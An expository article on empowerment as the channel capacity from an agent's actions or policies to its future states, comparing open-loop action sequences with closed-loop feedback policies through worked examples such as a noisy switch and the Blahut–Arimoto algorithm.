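# Empowerment as a measure of an agent's causal control through feedback policies

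## Actions, outcomes and channel capacity

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence its own future. It is measured in bits because it treats acting as sending a message through a channel. The agent's actions are the message, the world is the channel, and what the agent observes afterwards is the received signal. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, and zero when every action leads to the same outcome, because the outcome then carries no information about the action.

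Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a general principle of adaptive behaviour that would apply to bacteria as well as robots. Empowerment has since been put to other uses. For example, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies it as a candidate measure of the power that people keep when an AI system acts alongside them. Most calculations have assumed that the agent chooses all its actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. An agent that observes and adjusts can sometimes do more, and there is more than one way to measure the difference.

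### The loop between agent and world

An agent observes the world and acts, the world changes, and the agent observes it again. Describing this loop requires a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the present state is $s$ and the agent does $a$. The agent may see the state itself or only a sensor reading that depends on it.

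A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations. "Always go left" is a policy, and so is "go left until you see a wall, then turn round". The horizon is the number of steps over which empowerment measures influence. The measure covers only what the agent's actions can reach in that time, so a door six steps away adds nothing to a five-step score.

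Randomness can enter the loop as process noise or sensor noise, and much of what follows depends on the distinction. Process noise is randomness in how the state changes after an action. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) uses a standard test problem in which a taxi drives around a small grid and has a 20% chance of moving at random each time it tries to go in some direction. Sensor noise is error in what the agent observes of the state. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* uses a disk drive, which has both kinds of noise, as an example of a noisy channel. A patch of magnetic material that stores a bit may flip spontaneously, which is process noise, or the reading circuit may report the wrong value for an intact patch, which is sensor noise. Reading the disk again may correct a misreading, but it won't restore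 a flipped bit.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a random variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone looks:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. For a variable with only two values, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the formula becomes the binary entropy function,

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

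which peaks at 1 bit when $p$ is one half and falls to zero at either end. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has $h(0.1) = 0.469$ bits. That is more than most people would guess for so lopsided a coin.

Conditional entropy, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. The drop from one to the other is the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

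the average number of bits that $X$ reveals about $Y$. It is symmetric: $Y$ reveals exactly as much about $X$.

Now let $X$ be the input of a channel and $Y$ its output. The probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ describe the channel, but they do not settle the mutual information, which depends also on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

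Capacity depends only on the channel. It also assumes a sender who can set $X$ at will, and Klyubin and colleagues base their causal interpretation of capacity on this assumption.

Empowerment uses the maximum mutual information over all action distributions because giving every action equal probability can understate an agent's control. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. With equal probabilities, the outcome is nearly always the same and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, even though the agent can choose between two states. Giving the one odd action half the probability raises the mutual information to its maximum of 1 bit. When the maximum can't be found by inspection, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds it numerically. It starts with equal probabilities, raises those of actions whose outcomes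 stand out from the average outcome, lowers the rest, and repeats until the value converges.

### The 2005 definition

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a utility function for a specific task and have to write another when the task changes. Klyubin and colleagues asked whether nature had something more general. Homeostasis came close, because keeping certain variables steady is a universal mechanism, but the choice of variables has to evolve separately for each kind of organism. The researchers wanted a quantity that was universal, meaning it applied to any body and any niche, and local, meaning an organism could compute it without global knowledge of the world or an endless record of the past.

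The idea came partly from board games. Othello players improved a great deal once they discovered the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Other things being equal, it is better to have more. Sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person seem similar, since each brings more options. But Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, that counting actions is not enough, because many actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. Channel capacity accounts for both problems, since duplicate actions add nothing to it and unreliable actions add less than reliable ones.

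So they defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor reading. For $n$ actions starting at time $t$, with $O_{t+n}$ for the reading after the last of them,

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a_t,\ldots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\ldots,A_{t+n-1};\, O_{t+n}).$$

When $n = 1$, the message is a single action. This is enough for every example below except the box that the agent can push, which needs $n = 5$.

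Klyubin and colleagues deliberately chose the sensor as the receiving end. They give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make one particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any consequence of the firing, that influence does not count towards the patient's empowerment. Later authors, including Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, often use the state itself as the receiving end. The two versions coincide when the agent sees the whole state but can otherwise differ a good deal, so an empowerment value means little unless the outcome is specified.

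Empowerment is determined by the transition probabilities, the actions, the horizon and the outcome to be measured, with no reference to a goal or a reward. This makes the measure attractive but also limits it. In *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) concede that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state where its options are few, even if its designer wants it there. They also describe the idea that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment as a hypothesis that the work so far has not established.

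### Counting outcomes when nothing is random

Suppose every action has exactly one outcome. Then nothing about the outcome $S'$ remains uncertain once the action is known, $H(S' \mid A)$ is zero, and the mutual information is just $H(S')$. Entropy is greatest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by spreading its choices evenly over them. With $N$ distinguishable outcomes, Salge and colleagues therefore get

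$$\mathcal{E} = \log_2 N.$$

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate empowerment with an agent on an endless square grid. The agent can step left, right, forward or back, or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. The five actions lead to five different cells, so one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits wherever the agent stands. In a maze of ten by ten cells, where a step into a wall leaves the agent in place, one-step empowerment ranges from 2.32 bits in an open cell to 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back the way it came.

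Outcomes add to empowerment only if the agent's sensor can distinguish them. The same paper puts a box on the open grid and lets the agent push it. The agent can reach 61 cells in five moves, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Near the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the sensor can't detect the box, this gain disappears, even though the agent can still push the box as before.

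### A noisy switch

Counting fails when an action can have more than one outcome. The smallest example is a switch whose state is a single bit, off or on. The agent sees the switch without error. At each step, the agent either leaves the switch alone or flips it, and then process noise flips the switch with probability 0.1.

| Switch before | Action | Chance of off afterwards | Chance of on afterwards |
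|---|---|---|---|
| off | leave | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| off | flip | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| on | leave | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| on | flip | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Start with the switch off. Whichever action the agent takes, one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the uncertainty that remains once the action is known is $h(0.1) = 0.469$ bits. The agent cannot alter that term. It can alter $H(S')$, which is at most 1 bit and gets there when the agent flips and leaves with equal odds. Hence

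$$\mathcal{E}(\text{off}) = 1 - h(0.1) = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

The answer is the same with the switch on, by symmetry. This is the binary symmetric channel, which MacKay introduces with the same noise level of 0.1. Its capacity would be one bit if the accident never happened and zero if it happened half the time.

The agent gets its way 90% of the time, so the figure of 0.531 bits should not be read as a 53% success rate. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states. On that reading, the agent has $2^{0.531}$, or about 1.44, outcomes to choose from, where a perfect switch would offer 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the exact meaning concerns coding over many uses of the channel. Suppose the agent leaves a message by setting each switch once in a long row of such switches, all initially off. It could set them in groups of three,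 with every switch in a group set the same way, and have the reader go by the majority. MacKay works out that this cuts the error per bit of message from 10% to about 3%, but it uses three switches per bit. Cleverer codes can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below 0.531 bits per switch, and no code can do so at a higher rate. An agent that meets one switch once cannot spread a message over many switches, so for that agent the 0.531 bits is a score for the situation and does not guarantee anything about what happens this time.

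Adding sensor noise shows that empowerment depends on which variable is chosen as the outcome. Suppose the agent knows where the switch started, but its sensor misreads the switch one time in ten, independently of the accident. The reading then differs from what the agent intended whenever exactly one of the two errors occurs, which has probability 0.18. Empowerment falls to $1 - h(0.18) = 0.320$ bits if the outcome is the sensor reading, but stays at 0.531 bits if the outcome is the switch itself, because the sensor noise doesn't affect the switch.

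*Active Inference*, a 2026 paper on measuring agency in AI systems, calls the capacity under the true transition probabilities objective empowerment and the capacity under the agent's beliefs about them subjective empowerment (*Active Inference* (2026)). An agent convinced that its switch never slips has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit, even if the switch sometimes does slip.

Both calculations take the starting state as known, and the switch shows how much hangs on that. Suppose it is equally likely to be off or on at the start and there is no record of which. "Flip" now leads to off or on with equal odds, and so does "leave". The action reveals nothing about the outcome, and the capacity is zero. Salge and colleagues give the general rule: empowerment computed without knowledge of the state can never exceed the average of the values computed state by state, and it can vanish when they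 do not. For this reason most work since 2005 attaches the number to a state, as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Empowerment in this form assigns a score to a state, and an agent may or may not seek out high-scoring states. The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are part of calculating the score. For the switch, they give flipping and leaving equal probability, which would not be a sensible way to operate it. Controllers built on empowerment therefore use one distribution of actions to probe a state and another to act, as *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase "empowerment maximisation" only for training a policy to approach the capacity and to visit states where it is high. At the noisy switch, such a policy would have no better state to move to,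 since off and on both score 0.531 bits.

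## Action sequences fixed in advance

One action often reveals little about what an agent can do, because the nearest wall or movable box may be several steps away. Over a horizon of $n$ steps, open-loop empowerment therefore takes as its input a whole sequence of actions, which the agent fixes before the first step:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s_0) = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s_0).$$

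Here $s_0$ is the known starting state, $a_1$ is the action taken there, and $S_n$ is the state after the last action. The maximum runs over joint distributions, so the actions in a sequence may depend on one another. For example, an agent may choose only between "left, left" and "right, right". But no action may depend on anything the agent observes after the start. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, say that such an agent selects its actions "blindly". In their model, a random source independent of everything else picks the whole sequence. Any information about that source in the final reading must therefore have come through the actions, which justifies treating it as the agent's influence.

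### From one step to many

The transition probabilities describe a single step. To get the channel for $n$ steps, multiply them along each path from $s_0$ to $s_n$ and add up the paths:

$$p(s_n \mid s_0, a_1,\ldots,a_n) = \sum_{s_1}\cdots\sum_{s_{n-1}} \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

Jung and colleagues work through a small example with three states and two actions, A and D. In state 1, action A leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.9. The sequence AA ends in state 1 with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, because if the first A moves the agent out of state 1, the second cannot bring it back. Repeating this for every sequence gives a table with one row per sequence and one column per final state. Each sequence then counts as a single action, so everything that holds for one-step empowerment applies to it.

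The information splits into two entropies, as before:

$$I(A_1,\ldots,A_n; S_n \mid s_0) = H(S_n \mid s_0) - H(S_n \mid A_1,\ldots,A_n, s_0).$$

$H(S_n \mid s_0)$ measures the variety of final states. $H(S_n \mid A_1,\ldots,A_n, s_0)$ measures the uncertainty that remains once the starting state and the whole plan are known, all of which comes from process noise. If noise at step 1 puts the agent in the wrong cell, the agent still takes its planned second action, so the error carries over into $S_2$, where the noise of step 2 adds to it. The conditional entropy therefore includes all noise whose effects last until $S_n$.

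An agent that cannot respond to noise can still plan for it. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv had an algorithm select four sequences of four moves in a small grid world with several rooms. Without noise, the selected sequences did not always lead to different rooms. When each move had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the algorithm more often chose sequences that ended in different parts of the world, so that a random move was less likely to make one sequence end where another would.

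### The noisy switch over several steps

Take again the switch that process noise flips with probability 0.1 after each action. Its final state depends only on whether the total number of flips, deliberate and accidental, is even or odd. The $2^n$ possible sequences therefore fall into two groups, those with an even number of deliberate flips and those with an odd number. Accidents spoil the result when an odd number of them occur. Call the probability of this $q_n$. It obeys

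$$q_n = 0.9\,q_{n-1} + 0.1\,(1-q_{n-1}), \qquad q_0 = 0,$$

and the solution is $q_n = (1-0.8^n)/2$. As with a single action, the agent does best by giving each group half the probability, so $\mathcal{E}_n = 1 - h(q_n)$.

| Steps | Chance of a net accidental flip | Open-loop empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.079 |
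| 10 | 0.446 | 0.008 |

The two-step value equals that of one action followed by a faulty sensor reading, because in both cases two independent errors, each with a 10% chance, can occur between the agent's choice and the outcome. Over long horizons, each further step reduces the value to about 64% of what it was.

Students derive the same formula for a chain of binary symmetric channels in a 2019 problem set from EPFL, the Swiss technical university. According to the problem set, the capacity of the chain tends to zero if nothing processes the signal between channels. The open-loop agent is in the same position because it does nothing about the state of the switch between accidents.

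The fall from 0.531 to 0.008 bits occurs because the agent chooses its tenth action ten steps in advance, with almost no idea whether the switch will be off or on when the action takes place. The switch is no harder to operate, and the tenth action still has its intended effect nine times in ten.

A longer horizon can raise or lower the value, because an extra step can make new outcomes reachable but also add noise. In the three-state example, Jung and colleagues find that the effective number of outcomes from state 1 rises from 1.71 at one step to 2.17 at two, then falls to 2.02 by the fifth.

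When nothing is random, empowerment is still the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) confirms for action sequences. On the open grid, an agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ moves, so empowerment grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues point out that it jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to reach something unusual, such as an object the agent can manipulate.

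### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The best distribution is obvious for the switch because the switch is symmetric. In most noisy worlds, finding it requires the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The symbol $\mathbf{a}$ denotes a whole action sequence, and $p_k(\mathbf{a})$ is its probability after $k$ rounds of the algorithm.

1. Give every sequence the same probability, $p_0(\mathbf{a}) = 1/|\mathcal{A}|^n$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Other starting points work too, but as the 2013 survey by Salge and colleagues warns, no sequence may start at zero, because the algorithm only multiplies probabilities and could never raise it again.
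2. Compute the average outcome, $q_k(s) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} p_k(\mathbf{a})\,p(s \mid s_0,\mathbf{a})$.
3. For each sequence, compute how far its outcome stands out from that average, in bits: $d_k(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_s p(s \mid s_0,\mathbf{a}) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid s_0,\mathbf{a})}{q_k(s)}$.
4. Take $\sum_{\mathbf{a}} p_k(\mathbf{a})\,d_k(\mathbf{a})$ as the current estimate of empowerment, and stop if it is accurate enough.
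5. Otherwise multiply each $p_k(\mathbf{a})$ by $2^{d_k(\mathbf{a})}$, rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and go back to step 2.

In the earlier example, 99 of the 100 actions are equivalent. Every action starts with probability 0.01. The remaining action leads to a state whose average probability over all actions is 0.01, so its $d$ is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. For each of the others, $d$ is only $\log_2(1/0.99)$, or 0.0145 bits. Multiplying each probability by $2^d$ gives the remaining action a weight of $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ and the other 99 a combined weight of $0.99/0.99 = 1$. After rescaling, the remaining action has probability 0.5, and the estimate reaches its maximum of 1 bit after one update.

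The same thing happens in any deterministic world, since the first update gives each reachable outcome equal weight. In practice a program runs a little longer to confirm that the probabilities have stopped changing. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) reports three or four rounds in a deterministic arena. With noise, the outcomes of different sequences overlap and the probabilities settle more slowly.

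Jung and colleagues stop when the estimate changes by less than a chosen threshold. This is convenient, but a small change does not prove that the estimate is close to the maximum. It is safer to stop when the gap between the current estimate and the largest $d_k(\mathbf{a})$ is small enough, because the capacity always lies between them. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) includes a criterion for stopping within a chosen distance of capacity. At the maximum, every sequence with nonzero probability has the same $d$, and no other sequence has a larger one. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) identifies this optimality condition with the point where the algorithm's update leaves the probabilities unchanged.

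### The cost of a longer horizon

An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and 9,765,625 sequences of ten. The main problem is that each round of the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm has to go through every sequence and every outcome it may lead to. The number of rounds grows much more slowly. Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, proves that the rounds needed for a given accuracy grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of inputs, which here means roughly the logarithm of the horizon. The method that Jung and colleagues use for continuous states takes even more computation, growing as $|\mathcal{A}|^{2n}$, because it compares sampled outcomes of each sequence with every other sequence.

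Planning methods usually avoid this kind of growth with a Bellman recursion, which computes the value of a state over $n$ steps from the values of its successors over $n-1$ steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared empowerment with two other ways to drive an agent without external rewards. Only empowerment lacked a Bellman recursion, so computing it required a separate optimisation for every state.

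In the open grid, two-step empowerment cannot be calculated from the neighbouring states' one-step values alone, because those values don't indicate which outcomes the neighbours share. Each neighbour has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, which corresponds to five outcomes, but some of these outcomes overlap. For example, "left, forward" and "forward, left" end in the same cell. The 25 two-step sequences therefore reach only 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits.

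Process noise is another obstacle. A Bellman recursion picks the best second action separately for each state that the first action may lead to. An open-loop agent has to use the same second action in all of those states because it doesn't know which one it is in. At the switch, both possible successors have a one-step value of 0.531 bits, but the two-step value is 0.320 bits.

Computing time can affect what a study finds. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote put an agent on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. The agent could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. To compute empowerment, they carried the agent's belief about the food forward through each action sequence without using any observation made on the way. If a sequence reached a source at step two, the later actions could not depend on what the agent found there. The two sources are eight moves apart,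 but they used a horizon of five steps and decided against ten because of the computing time. Their empowerment agent stayed near one source, which they attribute to the short horizon. The result is therefore limited evidence about what an agent with a longer horizon would do.

### Shortcuts

Some sequences can be left out of the calculation without changing its result. Klyubin and colleagues observed that actions with the same effect on the sensor count as one logical action. Similarly, if two partial sequences give the same probabilities for the current state, they will give the same results under any continuation, so one of them can be dropped. For the switch, this leaves two sequences to consider at every step instead of $2^n$. In a deterministic world, it amounts to keeping a list of the states reached so far, so the five-step calculation on the open grid tracks 61 cells instead of 3,125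 sequences.

When even that list is too long, sampling can help. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, needed fast values for an agent that built structures in a deterministic block world. They tried $m$ random sequences and took the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. If a random sequence leads to state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the expected number of states found is about

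$$|\mathcal{S}| - \sum_{s}(1-p(s))^m,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number that the agent could reach. With ten equally likely states, 50 samples find nearly all of them. If one state takes 91% of the sequences and the other nine take 1% each, 100 samples find only 6.7 states on average. The estimate is then about 2.75 bits when the true value is 3.32. Sampling can only underestimate, and it tends to miss outcomes that few sequences reach.

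Anthony and colleagues pruned the set of action sequences to search. They examined all sequences of five moves, kept 16, extended each by every possible five moves, and repeated the process until the sequences were 15 moves long. This reduced the search from $4^{15}$, about a billion sequences, to 33,792. Their selection tended to keep sequences whose end points were hard to reach any other way, which random sampling is likely to miss. But the researchers stopped computing empowerment as a score for states and used the method to find useful patterns of action.

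Other methods replace the exact calculation. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) proposes an approximation for robots because Blahut–Arimoto is too slow to run while they move. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the channel as linear with Gaussian noise.

### When open-loop empowerment is the right measure

Open-loop empowerment became standard partly because the existing mathematics of one-way channels applies once a sequence counts as one action. Klyubin and colleagues knew in 2008 that they could include feedback, but said that it would make the computation more complicated. In a footnote to their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues guessed that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios while greatly increasing the computation required.

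That guess was reasonable for the mazes and grids of the early work. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, an agent can predict everything it will observe. A policy that responds to observations therefore produces a sequence of actions the agent could have chosen at the start, so the open-loop value is exact for the final state. However, the same survey cites a 2010 example by Capdepuy in which feedback increased empowerment, and the noisy switch gives no reason to expect the difference to be small.

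Even with noise, the open-loop value is exact when the agent cannot observe anything useful before the horizon ends. For example, engineers may send a spacecraft a batch of commands to carry out unchanged before the next contact. The open-loop and feedback values are also equal at a horizon of one step, because there is no later action for an observation to inform.

Researchers may also choose the open-loop form because it is easy to check. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which tests whether simple systems qualify as agents, allows only the action sequences that a system's initial budget covers and computes the capacity exactly. It describes this measure as deliberately simple, easy to audit, and easy to compare across controlled conditions.

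If the agent can observe and respond, the open-loop value is a lower bound on its empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that fixed sequences are policies that ignore every observation, so allowing other policies can never reduce the maximum. A high open-loop score therefore means the agent has at least that much influence, but a low one, such as the 0.008 bits at the switch, may mean either that the agent has little influence or that it would need to observe before acting to have more.

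## Policies as the inputs of the channel

An agent that can see the switch can correct accidents, and a measure of its influence should reflect that. But if the agent flips the switch because an accident has just turned it off, its action depends on the accident as well as on what the agent set out to do. Capacity is defined for a sender who can set the input at will, so these actions can't serve as the input. The agent can still choose its policy at will before the first step, so closed-loop empowerment uses the policy as the channel's input.

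### The definition

A deterministic policy $\pi$ for $n$ steps consists of a first action and a rule for every later step, which gives one action for each history of observations. If the agent sees the state, its action at step $t$ is $\pi_t(s_0,\ldots,s_{t-1})$. The probability of each final state comes from adding up paths, as it did for fixed sequences, except that the action now depends on the path:

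$$p(s_n \mid s_0,\pi)=\sum_{s_1}\cdots\sum_{s_{n-1}}\prod_{t=1}^{n}p\big(s_t\mid s_{t-1},\,\pi_t(s_0,\ldots,s_{t-1})\big).$$

This gives a table with one row per policy and one column per final state. Closed-loop empowerment with final-state output is the capacity of that channel,

$$\mathcal{E}^{\mathrm{cl}}_n(s_0)=\max_{p(\pi)} I(\Pi;\,S_n\mid s_0),$$

where $\Pi$ is the policy that the agent picks at the start and then follows.

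The message is the policy the agent picks. The mutual information is the average number of bits that an observer learns about this pick if they know the probability of each policy but see only the final state. The observer may learn much less about the actions, because one policy produces different actions depending on chance events, and two policies may produce the same actions.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) use this kind of definition in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. They define an option as a policy with a rule for stopping, and they maximise the mutual information between the option and the state in which it ends. Options that lead to the same state count as one, as duplicate actions do. Gregor and colleagues also interpret the mutual information in the other direction, so that two options differ to the extent that someone could infer from the final state which of them the agent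 followed. Their options may end at different times, whereas every policy in the formula above runs for $n$ steps.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have defined empowerment with the next action, a sequence of actions or the index of a closed-loop policy as the input. The paper uses the policy index because an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) reacts to what it observes, and the policy index captures what such an agent can do.

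*The Geometry of Empowerment* distinguishes potential empowerment, the maximum mutual information, from effective empowerment, the mutual information under a given set of policies. It illustrates the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. Potential empowerment is high at the top because many routes lead down from there. Effective empowerment measures how distinguishable the end points of a given set of routes are.

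### Shannon's strategies

The idea of using functions as inputs goes back to Shannon (1958), in *Channels with Side Information at the Transmitter*. In Shannon's problem, the channel has a state that varies at random from one symbol to the next. The sender sees the current state before choosing a symbol, but the receiver does not. Keshet, Steinberg and Merhav, in *Channel Coding in the Presence of Side Information*, describe how Shannon reduced this to an ordinary channel. The inputs of the new channel are functions from states to symbols, which Shannon called strategies. With $|\mathcal{X}|$ symbols and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, there are $|\mathcal{X}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ of them. The sender picks a strategy $t$ without looking at the state, and a device in front of the original channel looks up the symbol $t(s)$. Averaging over the states gives the new channel's probabilities,

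$$p(y\mid t)=\sum_s p(s)\,p(y\mid t(s),s),$$

and the capacity is the maximum of $I(T;Y)$ over distributions on strategies. Any code for the new channel works on the original with the same probability of error, and no code for the original can carry information at a higher rate than this capacity.

Kramer (2012), in *Information Networks With In-Block Memory*, gives a small example. The state is a fair coin worth 0 or 1, the sender adds 0 or 1 to it, and the receiver sees only the sum. A sender who can't see the coin can convey at most half a bit. A sum of 0 or 2 shows which number the sender added, but half the time the sum is 1, which either number could have produced.

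A sender who sees the coin can choose between two policies, "match the coin" and "oppose the coin". Matching gives a final sum of 0 or 2, and opposing always gives 1. The receiver can tell from the sum which policy the sender used, so the capacity is 1 bit. When the sum is 1, the receiver knows the policy but has no idea whether the sender's action was to add 0 or 1.

An agent's situation is more complicated because its early actions affect the states it sees later. Tatikonda and Mitter, in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback*, extend the construction to channels with memory whose past outputs return to the sender. The input is a code-function, which gives the next symbol for every record of past outputs. The sender picks it before transmission starts, so nothing that happens in the channel can influence the choice, and the channel with feedback becomes one without feedback.

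Kramer's version comes closest to empowerment. It treats a channel whose memory resets after each block of fixed length, as an agent might return to $s_0$ after every $n$ steps. The feedback may contain errors and may differ from what the receiver sees, so the theorem covers an agent with a faulty sensor and an observer who sees only the end of each run. The capacity is again the maximum mutual information over distributions on code-functions, but Kramer divides it by the block length, whereas empowerment is measured in bits per run. Kramer also shows that feedback within a block can raise the capacity but feedback from one block to the next cannot, so knowing how earlier runs ended does not increase an agent's empowerment.

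### Comparison with fixed sequences

Closed-loop empowerment is never below open-loop empowerment. To prove it, take any action sequence $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\ldots,a_n)$ and let $\pi_{\mathbf{a}}$ be the constant policy that takes action $a_t$ at step $t$ whatever the agent has observed. The final state then has the same probabilities under the policy as under the sequence:

$$p(s_n\mid s_0,\pi_{\mathbf{a}})=p(s_n\mid s_0,\mathbf{a}).$$

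Suppose each constant policy has the probability that its sequence has under the distribution that achieves open-loop empowerment, and every other policy has probability zero. The mutual information is then $\mathcal{E}_n(s_0)$. The maximum over all distributions on policies can't be smaller, so $\mathcal{E}^{\mathrm{cl}}_n(s_0)\ge\mathcal{E}_n(s_0)$.

The two values are equal in a deterministic world with a known starting state, because the agent learns nothing new from its observations. Both are $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of final states the agent can reach. For a measure that counts every state along the way, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report the same equality in their deterministic example.

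So far the policies have been deterministic. A policy may also be randomised, for instance by telling the agent to toss a coin when it sees a wall, but this adds nothing to the capacity. The agent could make all its coin tosses before the first step and write down what it will do after each possible history. It would then be following a deterministic policy. Call the randomised policy $U$ and the deterministic one that results from the tosses $\Pi$. The final state depends on $U$ only through $\Pi$, so by the data-processing inequality, which states that random processing of a message can't add information about it,

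$$I(U;S_n\mid s_0)\le I(\Pi;S_n\mid s_0).$$

Deterministic policies can do at least as well as randomised ones, because the observer doesn't see a randomised policy's random choices of action, which therefore have the same effect as extra noise. The initial choice among policies still needs to be random, since a message that never varies carries no information.

The same argument applies to a deterministic world with a faulty sensor. An agent that reacts to the sensor's random errors is in effect randomizing its actions, so the final-state value is still $\log_2 N$.

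### The noisy switch with feedback

In the switch example, closed-loop and open-loop empowerment differ from the second step on. The switch is initially off, and the agent acts twice, observing the switch in between. The agent has two possible first actions and four possible rules for choosing the second, so there are eight deterministic policies. The table gives the probability that each policy leaves the switch on.

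| Rule for the second action | After leaving the switch first | After flipping the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| leave, whatever it sees | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| flip, whatever it sees | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| flip if off, leave if on | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| leave if off, flip if on | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The constant policies fail 18% of the time because either of two accidents can spoil their result. The policies that react to the switch fail 10% of the time. Their first action makes no difference, so they reduce to two policies, "end with it on" and "end with it off". An agent that picks each with probability one half has a binary symmetric channel with an error rate of 0.1, which carries 0.531 bits.

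No other choice of policies can do better, over two steps or any other number. Suppose someone knew the agent's policy, the state just before the last action, and the last action itself. The final accident would still be unpredictable, so $H(S_n\mid\Pi,s_0)$ is at least $h(0.1)$. The entropy of a two-valued state is at most 1 bit. Hence, for every horizon,

$$\mathcal{E}^{\mathrm{cl}}_n(\text{off})=1-h(0.1)=0.531\text{ bits}.$$

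At ten steps the open-loop value was 0.008 bits. The entire fall from 0.531 was therefore due to committing to actions without looking. The agent doesn't need to look before every action, because one look just before the last action removes the effect of every earlier accident. If its last look comes before the final two actions, it can't correct for accidents in either of them, and the value is 0.320 bits, the same as for a two-step fixed sequence.

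Feedback lets an agent cancel noise that it observes while it can still correct it. How much this helps depends on when the noise arrives and what the agent must give up to correct it, as two more of Kramer's examples show. In one, the sender transmits two bits. The first always arrives intact, and before sending the second, the sender learns whether noise will flip it. If a flip has probability 0.1, the pair carries 1.531 bits without feedback and the full 2 bits with it, because the sender can invert the second bit in advance whenever noise will flip it.

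The other example is a memory with a rewrite option. A writer tries to store a bit but stores the wrong value with probability $\delta$. The writer then checks the result and may either leave it alone, in which case it doesn't change, or write again with the same chance of failure. The final value is wrong only if both attempts fail, so the capacity is $1-h(\delta^2)$, or 0.919 bits for $\delta=0.1$. The noisy switch has the same error rate and also allows a second action, but its capacity remains 0.531 bits because an error can occur even when the agent leaves the switch alone.

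### Too many policies to list

The obvious way to compute closed-loop empowerment is to list the deterministic policies and run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the table. Kramer confirms that the algorithm applies, since the mutual information is concave in the distribution over code-functions. The trouble is the length of the list. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible observations after each step, the number of policies is

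$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|^{t-1}},$$

because the rule for step $t$ has to give an action for each of the $|\mathcal{S}|^{t-1}$ histories that may precede it. For the switch, three steps give $2\times 2^2\times 2^4=128$ policies, where there were 8 action sequences. Ten steps give $2^{1023}$, a number with 308 digits, against 1,024 sequences. The growth is doubly exponential in the horizon.

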